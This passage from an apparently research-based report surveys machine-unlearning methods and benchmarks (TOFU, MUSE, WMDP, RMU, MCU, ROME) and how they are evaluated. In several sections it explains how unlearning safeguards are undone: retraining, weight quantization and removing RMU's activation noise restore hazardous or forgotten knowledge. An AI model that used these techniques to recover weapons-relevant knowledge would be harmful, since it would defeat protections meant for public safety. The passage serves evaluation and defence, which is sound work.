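It is hard to say how much Llama 2 should have forgotten, because nobody knows exactly what it would have been like without Harry Potter. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) solved this problem in *TOFU* by having GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors, then fine-tuning a model on all 4,000 pairs. The task is to make the model forget two, ten or twenty of the authors. Because the facts appear nowhere else, the researchers can also fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on only the remaining authors and use that copy as the ideal result.

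In a first version, most of the invented authors were born between 1970 and 1980, and many of their book titles contained words like "echoes" or "whispers". A model could have guessed such details without learning them, so Maini and colleagues specified each author's birthplace, genre and parents' occupations in advance.

One of the benchmark's two scores, which the paper calls model utility, measures the model's usefulness. It combines results on the remaining invented authors, on real authors, and on general facts. The results on real authors show whether unlearning has damaged the model's knowledge of related subjects.

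The score for forgetting is more complicated. For each question about a forgotten author, the testers compute a ratio:

truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers / probability of a reworded right answer

The testers adjust the probabilities for length, then divide the average for the wrong answers by the figure for the right one. If the wrong answers average 0.1 and the right one has 0.4, the ratio is 0.25, so the model still gives the right answer a higher probability even if it no longer writes it. The testers then use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the altered model's ratios with those of the copy that never saw the forgotten authors. The resulting p-value is the forgetting score, and a value above 0.05 means that the test found no significant difference between the two models' ratios.

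Maini and colleagues tried four methods, and none worked well. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the exercise, gradient ascent reached its best result at forgetting two authors after only six training steps, then rapidly got worse. A developer could stop training at the best point, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when it occurred.

NPO was much more stable than gradient ascent. With twenty authors to forget, NPO combined with training on the retain set was the only method that passed the 0.05 mark and kept most of the model's usefulness. By giving the retain set more weight, Zhang and colleagues could make the model forget 90 percent of the authors. After NPO, the model answered questions about the forgotten authors in fluent sentences with the wrong facts, while after gradient ascent it tended to repeat words.

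The forgetting score is easier to pass when there is less to forget, because the test uses fewer questions. A test of forgetting two authors has only 40, so the share of questions below a given ratio must differ by about 30 percentage points between the altered model and the ideal one before the p-value drops below 0.05. With 300 questions, the most that Zhang and colleagues used, a difference of 11 points is enough. A high score for forgetting two authors is therefore weak evidence that the two models match.

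A method can also get that score without changing the model. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports 0.99 out of 1 for forgetting two of the 200 authors. Its method trains an assistant model to remember what the main model should forget, then subtracts the assistant's output scores from the main model's whenever the main model answers. Ren and colleagues classify such methods as suppression. Anyone who ran the main model without the assistant would again get answers about all 200 authors.

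### MUSE: whole books and repeated requests

TOFU tests models only with questions and answers about short, invented biographies. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the Harry Potter books and a collection of BBC news articles. It tests three things the owner of a text might want: that the model doesn't recite the text, can't answer questions about it, and shows no sign of having been trained on it. It also tests what matters to the company, which is whether the model stays useful and whether unlearning still works when requests are large or come one after another.

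For the Harry Potter test, researchers took a model that had not been trained on the books and fine-tuned it on the books and on articles from a Harry Potter fan wiki. They then tried to make it forget the books while retaining what it had learned from the wiki. A second model, fine-tuned only on the wiki, showed what a perfect result would be. Scores out of 100 measure how much the model's wording overlaps with the correct text.

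| Model | Recites the books | Answers questions on the books | Answers questions on the wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Never trained on the books | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NPO with training on the wiki | 0 | 0 | 22.8 |
| NPO with a penalty for drifting on the wiki | 17.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| Subtracting the scores of a model trained on the books | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 |

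The model that never saw the books still scored 28.9 on questions about them. Some of that score comes from chance overlap in wording, but the wiki also describes the same characters and events. A model that had perfectly forgotten the books would therefore score above zero. Gradient ascent and plain NPO scored zero because they destroyed the model's ability to answer anything.

NPO with a penalty for drifting came close to the ideal on the first two measures but lost a third of its score on the wiki. The last row of the table shows a simplified relative of Eldan and Russinovich's method that adjusts the model's output without changing its weights. It largely stopped the model from reciting the books but hardly affected its answers to questions about them. That would help a company facing a copyright claim over exact wording, as OpenAI did in Munich, much more than a company ordered to remove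 the subject.

The damage might be smaller with other settings. Lee and colleagues stopped each training run once its wiki score fell below the score of the model never trained on the books. The starting model was already below that score, so most of the runs presumably ended after a single pass.

Lee and colleagues checked for signs of past training by comparing how well the model predicted the text it was meant to forget with how well it predicted similar text it had never seen. If it predicts the forgotten text much better, it was probably trained on it. If it predicts that text much worse, someone has probably tried to remove it, which also reveals that the model was trained on it. Nearly every method left the forgotten text either too easy or too hard to predict. Gradient ascent gave the best result on the news articles, but the resulting model could no longer answer any questions.

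The models became less useful as Lee and colleagues increased the news articles to be forgotten from 0.8 million fragments to 3.3 million. When they split the larger collection into four equal requests and carried them out in turn, usefulness tended to fall with each. European erasure requests arrive all the time, so a company that unlearned them one by one would gradually make its model less useful. It could restart from the original model each time with a longer list, but the growing list would then cause the same damage as any large request.

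### Rounding the weights

Developers usually store each weight as a 16-bit number. To run a model on cheaper hardware, people often round the weights to 4 bits, which leaves only 16 possible values. Researchers have found that this rounding, called quantization, can bring back text that a model was trained to forget.

Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.412 to 0.418, and the nearest values that rounding permits are 0.40 and 0.45. Both numbers round to 0.40, so rounding erases the change. If this happens to enough weights, much of the unlearning disappears. This is more likely when a developer keeps the changes small to protect the model's usefulness.

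Someone may round, or quantize, a model's weights without trying to recover anything. A regulator who tested only the full-precision version could approve the model while customers were running a rounded version that still produced the forbidden text. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) includes quantization, further training and adversarial prompts among its tests of unlearning.

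### Newer methods and the trouble with the benchmarks

In *OBLIVIATE*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2025) report some of the strongest recent results on unlearning Harry Potter. They use GPT-4o to pick out the words that belong to the books and train the model to give those words a probability of zero. At the same time, they train it to imitate models fine-tuned on similar documents and on novels in other styles, and to keep its original predictions on encyclopedia articles.

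They compared the result with older methods on multiple-choice questions about Harry Potter, on MMLU (a broad test of school and university subjects), and on how fluently the model writes. Random guessing would score about 25 percent on questions with four options and 50 percent on those with two.

| Method | Harry Potter, four options | Harry Potter, two options | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
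| Original model | 37.6% | 62.1% | 46.4% | 4.02 |
| Eldan and Russinovich | 33.9% | 56.3% | 43.1% | 3.59 |
| Gradient ascent | 26.4% | 49.9% | 26.9% | 1.00 |
| NPO | 30.7% | 60.2% | 44.9% | 2.97 |
| OBLIVIATE | 25.8% | 49.6% | 45.6% | 4.11 |

OBLIVIATE reduced the model's test score to the level of guessing and lowered its MMLU score by less than one percentage point, a clear improvement on the methods of 2023 and 2024. But the original model scored only about 12 points above guessing on the test, so that test score had little room to fall. Xu and colleagues also trained the model on the probabilities of particular words, so it is unclear whether the activations still contain the answers, as they did in Lynch and colleagues' probes.

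Researchers still rely heavily on the older benchmarks. In late 2025, *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* called TOFU the "de facto testbed" for the field. In both TOFU and MUSE, researchers add the material to a finished model shortly before trying to remove it. A government would usually be concerned about knowledge that a model picked up from thousands of documents in pretraining, which may be much harder to remove.

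Multiple-choice tests can also understate the damage from unlearning. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* finds this problem with methods such as NPO, because a model can pick the right letter and still be unable to write a sensible answer. The paper proposes testing written answers as well. In the table above, NPO lowered the model's MMLU score only slightly but cut its fluency score by a quarter.

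Unlearning can also turn single words from the forgotten material into triggers. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes research in which a model gave worse answers to harmless questions containing such words. After an order to remove Tiananmen, for example, a model might give a nonsensical answer to a tourist asking which metro station is closest to the square. A benchmark whose questions never mix the forgotten subject with retained ones would miss this damage.

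*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) tries to fix some of these weaknesses. It tests NPO, a simplified successor called SimNPO, and three other methods, including RMU, which alters a model's activations. It runs several adversarial prompting techniques on each altered model and records the best score any of them gets on the forgotten subject. It also includes questions just outside that subject to see whether the model can still answer them.

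Better tests may never be able to prove that unlearning worked, though they can show that it failed. Maini and colleagues cite a proof that in some circumstances nobody can verify unlearning, even with a complete record of how the developer trained the model.

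## Removing knowledge useful for biological weapons: unlearning by altering activations

Knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon lacks the distinctive names that make a novel easy to target for unlearning. Most of it is ordinary microbiology, spread over thousands of published papers, and scientists use the same facts to develop vaccines and gene therapies. A single fact is usually harmless, and the danger comes from combining many of them.

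Researchers have therefore looked for ways to reduce a model's knowledge of a whole field without listing every fact in it. The best-known method, RMU, disrupts the activations that hazardous texts produce. It lowered test scores almost to the level of guessing, but further training restored most of the knowledge. Newer methods resist such retraining much better, at least in tests on small models.

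### A public test of hazardous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both RMU and the test that most later work relies on. The test, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 are about biology, 1,987 about cybersecurity and 408 about chemistry. Academics and consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

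A public test of weapons knowledge could help an attacker, so the researchers asked about subjects that lead up to the dangerous knowledge, are closely related to it, or form a small part of it. They dropped any question that an expert considered sensitive, had two more experts check each biology and chemistry question, and took legal advice on US export controls. They also focused on knowledge useful for attacks, because removing knowledge of laboratory safety rules would make a model worse for everyone.

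This makes the score an indirect measure. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help much with a weapon. A high score is harder to interpret, because a model might know the individual facts without being able to combine them into a plan. Some critics also argue that materials and equipment are a bigger obstacle than knowledge. Li and colleagues reply that laboratory automation and outsourcing may make equipment easier to get, and that some knowledge helps people work around shortages.

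### How RMU works

RMU stands for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, where "representation" means activations. The developer needs a forget set and a retain set. For the biology forget set, Li and colleagues used research papers from which the experts had written the questions. For the retain set, they used general text from Wikipedia. They didn't train on the questions because they wanted a method that could weaken a model's knowledge of a whole field from a limited sample of text.

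Training then adjusts the weights to lower the sum of two losses:

forget loss = average of ‖h − c·u‖² over the forget set

retain loss = average of ‖h − h₀‖² over the retain set

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

Here h is the altered model's activations at one chosen layer for one fragment of text, and h₀ is the original model's activations at that layer for the same fragment. The double bars mean that the program subtracts one list of numbers from the other, squares each difference and adds the squares. The vector u has length one and random entries, which the developer draws once and keeps throughout training. The constant c sets the target vector's length, and α sets how much the retain loss counts.

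Suppose the layer had only two entries, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, so that the target is (6, 8). If a passage from a virology paper produces the activations (2, −1), its forget loss is 4² + 9² = 97. Training moves the activations towards (6, 8), which is more than four times as long and unrelated to the passage's content. Suppose the same training also shifts the activations for a Wikipedia article on bridges from (1, 2) to (1.1, 2). The retain loss is only 0.01, but with α at 1,200, the value Li and colleagues used for their smallest model, it adds 12 to the total loss, so even a slight drift on ordinary text raises the total substantially.

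The method can aim at a random vector because the direction hardly matters. An earlier version used a direction meant to make the model resemble a novice in the subject, but Li and colleagues found that a random vector of the same length worked equally well. The benefit came from making the activations much larger, which seems to leave the later layers unable to process them.

The training takes little compute because the program computes the loss at a single layer and changes weights only in that layer and the two before it. In the smallest model, Li and colleagues chose the seventh layer. They changed only the blocks that researchers believe store most of a model's facts, and tried between 150 and 500 training steps.

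Unlike gradient ascent, RMU gives training a definite point to reach. It also doesn't teach the model to write any particular wrong answer.

### What the scores lost, and what virology lost

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open-weight models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after. Guessing would score 25.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
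| WMDP, biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU, college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU, virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU, computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

Three older unlearning methods did much worse on Zephyr. The one that lowered the biology score the most brought it down only to 43.8 and left the model barely able to hold a conversation.

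RMU barely lowered the overall MMLU score, but that score averages more than fifty subjects, so it can fall by less than a point even when a model loses one subject completely. Two of the three models' scores on an introductory virology test fell to about the level of guessing, while college biology scores fell by at most five points. Overlapping directions would produce roughly this pattern.

Part of the cause is the retain set, since Wikipedia text gives little indication of which parts of virology to keep. Li and colleagues had also collected ordinary biology papers for the retain set, but RMU worked better without them, because training on papers so similar to the forget set tended to restore the forgotten material. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes the problem to the method itself, since RMU alters all the activations regardless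 of which features they encode, and proposes a more selective version.

Targets with clearer boundaries may be easier to remove. In a side experiment, Li and colleagues used RMU on school and university physics. Physics scores fell considerably, while mathematics scores changed little. They didn't attempt to unlearn chemistry, because they weren't sure the safety benefit would outweigh the damage.

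They suggest running two models to deal with the loss of virology knowledge. The public would get the altered model, and approved virologists or security researchers would get the original through a controlled service. The provider would have to check who its customers are and what they want. It would also have to keep the original weights, so a government that wanted the knowledge gone altogether would still have to worry about their theft.

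Some evidence suggests that the lower scores carry over to more dangerous material. The experts had set aside 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and Zephyr scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. Probes had recovered the answers to Harry Potter questions from a supposedly altered model, but they did only slightly better than guessing on models altered with RMU.

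Li and colleagues took the probe results as a sign that RMU does more than hide information. But *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a later analysis on the AI Alignment Forum, describes RMU as mainly flooding the activations with junk whenever the subject is hazardous. When the researchers removed the junk, the model mostly wrote coherently again and recovered a significant part of its hazardous knowledge. A probe trained on activations full of junk could easily miss knowledge that the weights still hold.

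### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Li and colleagues also trained an altered model further on the cybersecurity forget set, and its score on the cybersecurity questions recovered. They consider this retraining outside the threat they meant to address, because a company that runs its own model can apply RMU just before offering the model to customers. But anyone can retrain an open-weight model this way.

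But the result doesn't show whether RMU had removed the knowledge. A model that had lost it could have learned it again from the same documents. To tell relearning from recovery, testers need to retrain the model on material that doesn't contain the answers.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that does this. They begin with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, the original model's weights would have been slightly different. After successful removal, the weights should be no different whichever year was true. Write Y for the true answer, θ for the weights after the original training and U for the unlearning process. Removal then means:

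I(U(θ); Y) = 0

The letter I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. The definition makes sense only for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it in four steps:

1. They collect facts that are independent of one another, so that learning some of them doesn't help anyone guess the rest.
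2. They apply an unlearning method to all of the facts.
3. They retrain the altered model on four fifths of the facts.
4. They test it on the remaining fifth, which the retraining didn't include.

Suppose the model has unlearned the years of several hundred events. Retraining it on the year Pac-Man came out can't teach it the year Juan Carlos became King of Spain. If it can give that year after the retraining, the year must still have been in the weights, and the retraining only undid whatever kept the model from using it.

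Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with four sets of facts. The first contains the dates of 20th-century events. The second uses questions from broad categories of MMLU, so that the retraining and the final test cover different fields. For the third, they cut the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP from 3,260 questions to 785 by removing questions that were similar to each other. The fourth contains random birth years for made-up people, which they first had to teach the model by fine-tuning.

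They tried RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on a retain set, and training on wrong answers. In the main comparison, they let each method lower the model's accuracy on retained material by at most 5 percent. They used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining, so that a model couldn't pass just by losing the ability to answer in one format.

Their measure is the recovery rate, which compares the altered model with the original after both have had the same retraining:

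recovery rate = altered model's accuracy on the held-out facts / original model's accuracy on them

If the original model scored 70 percent and the altered one 62, the recovery rate would be 89 percent. A model that had lost all the relevant knowledge would still get a quarter of the answers right by guessing, so the lowest possible recovery rate in this example is 25/70, or 36 percent.

For all three sets of knowledge from pretraining, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88 percent. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model's accuracy on retained material fell to 25 percent, and retraining still recovered most of the dates. They also retrained the altered Zephyr model that Li and colleagues had released, and recovered most of its lost accuracy.

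Some of the recovered accuracy on the biology questions could come from educated guessing, since a model with good general knowledge of biology would probably score above 25 percent on them anyway. That explanation doesn't work well for the dates, because the wrong options are often only a few years from the right one, and knowing roughly when something happened helps little in choosing between 1973 and 1975.

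### The corrected birthdays

In the first version of the paper, retraining also brought back the made-up birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger found that a few people appeared more than once with different birthdays. They replaced the duplicates, reran the experiments and published the new results with a note on the error. On the corrected set, the recovery rate was below 35 percent for gradient ascent with a retain set and for training on wrong answers. That is about what guessing would produce, so these two methods seem to have removed the information. The rate for RMU was still high.

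Another of their experiments suggests that retraining can bring back facts as isolated as random birthdays if they are still in the weights. They taught a model a set of birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them while changing only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first half. Unlearning lowered the model's accuracy to 35 percent, and retraining on some of the birthdays raised it to 83 percent on the others. The test can therefore detect hidden birthdays, so its failure to find any in the repaired set is reasonably good evidence that they were removed.

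The correction therefore shows that information can be removed from a finished model in at least one case. It also casts doubt on favourable results from benchmarks such as TOFU and MUSE, which likewise test material that a model learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially and that later training can easily reverse it. This would explain why the same methods removed birthdays but not the dates of historical events, although a single dataset can't establish it. Random birthdays differ from real facts in other ways, such as having no connection with anything else the model knows.

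If the explanation is right, what an authority can reasonably demand depends on when the model learned the knowledge. A hospital that has fine-tuned a model on its own records might really be able to remove one patient's details. But a model learns a branch of biology during pretraining, and all the methods that Deeb and Roger tried failed to remove knowledge learned at that stage.

A good result on this test doesn't prove that a method has removed the knowledge, because the method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that uncovering some facts would not uncover the others. The test also needs separate facts, so it can't show whether a model has lost a skill such as programming. This makes it less useful for biological weapons, where the worry is partly that a model could solve problems as they come up.

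### Why forgetting reverses

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) suggest why retraining works so well. They recorded the activations that the texts in the forget set produce in Llama 3.1 8B and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these activations differ most from text to text. This method first finds the direction with the widest spread, then the direction at right angles to it with the widest remaining spread, and so on. A few of these directions, the dominant components, accounted for most of the variation, and many minor components accounted for the rest. The researchers believe that the dominant components represent what many texts have in common and the minor ones represent what is particular to each text.

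They then measured how far each component moved during unlearning and how much of the movement retraining reversed:

recovery = (reading after retraining − reading after unlearning) / (original reading − reading after unlearning)

If unlearning lowers a reading from 5 to 1 and retraining raises it to 4.6, the recovery is 3.6/4, or 90 percent. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and their recovery was often above 90 percent. Unlearning hardly changed the minor components, but those changes were more likely to remain after retraining.

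A simplified mathematical model of training gives the same pattern. If σ² is the variance along a component, T the number of retraining steps and k a constant, then:

recovery ≈ 1 − e^(−kσ²T)

If kσ²T is 3 for a dominant component, retraining recovers 95 percent of it. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, kσ²T is 0.03 and the recovery is 3 percent. By this formula alone, retraining for a hundred times as long would recover the minor component too. Xiao and colleagues argue that this wouldn't happen in practice, because different examples push the minor components in different directions and the pushes largely cancel out. The derivation treats the network as almost linear, so it supports the general pattern better than it supports any particular figure.

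Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore subtracts the average direction and the most dominant components from the activations before computing the forget loss, using the same projection formula that removes a single concept. The loss then depends on what remains, so training has to act mainly on the minor components. The subtraction happens only during training, and the finished model runs normally with changed weights.

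MCU can be added to RMU or to another forget loss, MLP Breaking, which trains selected blocks until their outputs on hazardous text no longer point in the original direction. It can also be combined with CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations), which Filip Sondej and Yushi Yang published in 2025. CIR removes dominant components too, but from each update to the weights. Xiao and colleagues compared the combinations using Deeb and Roger's test. These are the results for biology, in percent:

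| Method | MMLU | Biology after unlearning | Biology after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 64.0 | not applicable |
| RMU | 45.5 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 46.5 | 28.0 | 48.7 |
| RMU + CIR | 63.7 | 27.9 | 47.6 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 63.5 | 32.2 | 39.5 |
| MLP Breaking | 58.7 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 60.3 | 29.1 | 57.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 64.8 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
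| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.5 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

The model in the last row was retrained on four fifths of the questions but still did hardly better than guessing on the rest, and its general knowledge was almost intact. The same combination ended at 31.6 percent on cybersecurity, compared with 55.8 for MLP Breaking alone, and at 30.9 percent on the dates of historical events, compared with 51.5.

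But most of the improvement comes from CIR. By itself, MCU lowered the post-retraining biology score by about one point. Adding it to MLP Breaking and CIR lowered the score by another 3.3 points. That drop could be chance, because each split of the biology test has fewer than 157 questions, which makes the standard error at least 3.5 points. The evidence for MCU is better on cybersecurity, where it lowered the final score from 37.2 to 31.6.

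Xiao and colleagues emphasise the gap between the scores before and after retraining, which MCU narrowed from 17.0 to 5.7 points on cybersecurity. About half of the narrowing came from a higher score before retraining. Without MCU, that score was 20.2 percent, worse than guessing. A model that does worse than guessing may be avoiding the right answers, which requires retaining some information about them.

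They also tested whether the choice of components matters. Subtracting the same number of random directions, or of components from the middle of the ranking, left the cybersecurity score after retraining at about 37 percent, no better than without MCU, which supports their explanation. The method is sensitive to its settings, though. On biology, subtracting only two directions gave 36.7 percent after retraining, worse than without MCU, while subtracting four to 32 gave 24 to 27 percent. MCU also narrowed the gap in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, but all three models are very small by current standards.

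### Which tests the robust methods have passed

Earlier methods designed to resist retraining have a poor record. RepNoise adds noise to a model's activations on harmful text. Deeb and Roger tried a wide range of training settings on a RepNoise model from the method's developers and recovered as much accuracy as they got by training the original model. The developers of another method, TAR, showed that their own method failed against a common alternative form of fine-tuning. Xiao and colleagues tried sharpness-aware minimisation, which smooths the training so that small changes to the weights should matter less. It gave inconsistent results and often harmed the rest of the model.

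CIR and MCU have so far done well in tests that retrain the model on some of the forgotten facts. RepNoise also did well until someone searched more widely for successful attacks, so independent testers would need to search as widely for attacks on the new methods before a regulator relied on them. Xiao and colleagues didn't test resistance to adversarial prompts or to rounding the weights. Researchers have bypassed RMU and similar methods in several ways other than retraining, and *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, which covers work up to mid-2026, found no method that reliably achieves true forgetting.

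According to the survey, the strength of unlearning required also depends on the kind of information. For copyrighted text, it is usually enough that the model stops reciting it. Hazardous knowledge requires at least true forgetting, the survey says, because a determined attacker may have the weights. RMU could still be a useful addition to filters for a company that keeps its weights private.

Xiao and colleagues report MMLU only as a single average, which does not show how much neighbouring subjects were damaged. In the RMU experiments, the same average did not reveal the loss of virology. Until someone publishes separate scores for virology and related medicine, it is unclear whether the newer methods are more precise or only more durable.

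These methods are not specific to weapons. Xiao and colleagues warn that durable unlearning could also suppress beneficial knowledge or remove a model's safety training. Their experiment made a small model lose the dates of real 20th-century events, and a government could supply a forget set on history it dislikes. So far the experiment shows only that the model can no longer pick the right year from a list, not that it has lost all knowledge of what happened.

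## Changing one fact or erasing one concept inside the network

Methods such as RMU start from a collection of documents and let training determine which weights change. The most literal way to carry out an order would be to find the part of the network that holds a fact or concept and change only that part. Researchers can do this with single facts in small models, and the edited model then gives the new answer almost every time. But it often fails to update facts that follow from the new answer, and the old fact may remain in weights that the edit didn't touch. Erasing a whole concept is harder. The newest methods are harder to reverse by retraining than older ones, but they still damage the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

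### Finding where a fact is

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the best-known method for editing a fact, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). To decide where to edit, they developed causal tracing, which runs the same sentence through the model three times:

1. They give the model "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record all its activations. The model predicts "Seattle".
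2. They add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle". The model loses track of the subject, and "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
3. They repeat the noisy run but put back one of the recorded activations, at one layer and for one fragment of the text. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carries information about the answer.

They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last fragment of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 of those points.

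Besides its attention heads, each layer contains a feed-forward block, which processes each fragment separately. Restoring the output of the feed-forward blocks at the end of the subject's name brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring the output of the attention heads there brought back only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

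### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

ROME treats part of a feed-forward block as a store of keys and values. The first half of the block turns "Space Needle" into a list of numbers, the key k. The second half multiplies k by a table of weights, W, to produce the value, another list of numbers that later layers can use to output "Seattle" as the tower's location.

To move the Space Needle to Paris, the program first computes the tower's key, k\*, as an average over 50 short random texts that end with its name. It then searches for a value, v\*, that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the block's normal output. A penalty discourages values that would change what kind of thing the model takes the Space Needle to be. Finally, the program changes the weights so that the key produces the new value:

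Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Λ is the difference between the new value and the old one, divided by a number that makes the result exact. The added table is a rank-one matrix, which is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. C records how strongly ordinary text uses each part of a key. Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia articles.

C is there to protect the other facts in the store. Suppose keys had only two entries, whose squares averaged 100 and 1 over ordinary text. Let the Space Needle's key be (1, 1) and an unrelated key be (10, 0). Without C, the update would change the unrelated key's value by 10/2, or five times as much as the Space Needle's. With C, the row in the formula becomes (0.01, 1), so the update depends mostly on the second entry, which is usually much smaller in ordinary text. The unrelated value then changes by 0.1/1.01,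 or about a tenth as much as the Space Needle's.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting false statements. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the false answer became more likely than the true one in 99.9 percent of cases, and in 99.1 percent when they reworded the question. For similar subjects, whose answers should have stayed the same, the true answer was more likely in 78.9 percent of cases, compared with 83.0 percent before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning inserted the false statements just as reliably, but it left the true answer more likely in only 10.3 percent of cases involving similar subjects.

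The test is lenient, because "Paris" only has to become more likely than "Seattle", which can remain a fairly likely answer. An edit also works in only one direction, so changing the Space Needle's location in the model doesn't change its answer about Seattle's most famous landmark, which needs a separate edit. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. They warn that an edited model will guess plausible but baseless new facts.

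Methods like ROME seem best suited to corrections, such as replacing the wrong date of birth that noyb complained about. Meng and colleagues designed ROME to make this kind of narrow change, but their purpose was to study how models store facts, not to provide a practical tool. Erasure requests fit less well because they supply no new answer to insert.

### An edit can work where the fact is not

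Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether causal tracing shows where to edit in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and found many outside the layers that developers usually edit. They then applied ROME at several layers and compared its success with the tracing results.

ROME achieved 99 percent of the possible improvement at its usual layer, the sixth, and more than 96 percent at every other layer tested except the last. At the sixth layer, edits worked slightly less well for the facts that tracing had located there. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent.

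The result was similar when Hase and colleagues tried to erase facts by making the true answer less likely. Across the editing tasks and methods they tried, tracing explained at most another 3.2 percent of the variation. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, so an edit in one layer can override information from other layers.

If an edit succeeds in a layer that doesn't store the fact, its success is not evidence that an order to remove the fact has been carried out. The original weights may still produce "Seattle" while the edited weights override that output. This would be suppressing the fact rather than removing it, even though the change is inside the weights.

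Edits can also leave evidence. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how one can use the rank-one pattern to find the layer edited with ROME, and the altered weights to find the kind of fact that was edited. An inspector could use this to confirm that a developer had made an edit, and the public could use it to look for signs of censorship in an open-weight model.

### Related facts stay behind

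If Lionel Messi changes football clubs, the league he plays in and the country he lives in may change too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls these further changes ripple effects and introduces a benchmark of several thousand edits, each with questions about facts up to two steps away from the edited one.

One example from Cohen and colleagues adds a brother to the singer Prince's family. The model should then name Prince as that brother's sibling and state the profession of Prince's sibling. It should give the same answer when asked about "Prince Roger Nelson" or the founder of Paisley Park Records, since both are Prince. It should still name Prince's other siblings and the same mother. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and questions the model could answer before the edit.

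The average scores for ROME and two other editing methods were between 38 and 66 percent. Scores were at least 86.8 percent in every setting when the test used another name for the same person. They were much lower for logical consequences, especially for famous subjects. After ROME edits to GPT-J, the score for logical consequences was 53.8 percent for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 percent for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues think this may be because a famous subject has many more facts connected to it. The score for popular subjects is more relevant here because governments mostly want to change model output about famous subjects.

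Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing the weights. When Cohen and colleagues began each question with "Imagine that" and the new fact, Meta's first LLaMA model scored 29 points higher on average than it did after ROME edits. A provider could do something similar with a system prompt. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, and ROME's scores rose with model size in tests of models with up to 20 billion parameters, so newer models may do better. Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026 (*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*).

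An edit can also change facts that seem unrelated to the edited one. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes this mainly to correlations between facts in the model's internal space, which don't always match the way people group facts. A developer therefore can't find all the side effects by listing subjects that seem related to the edit.

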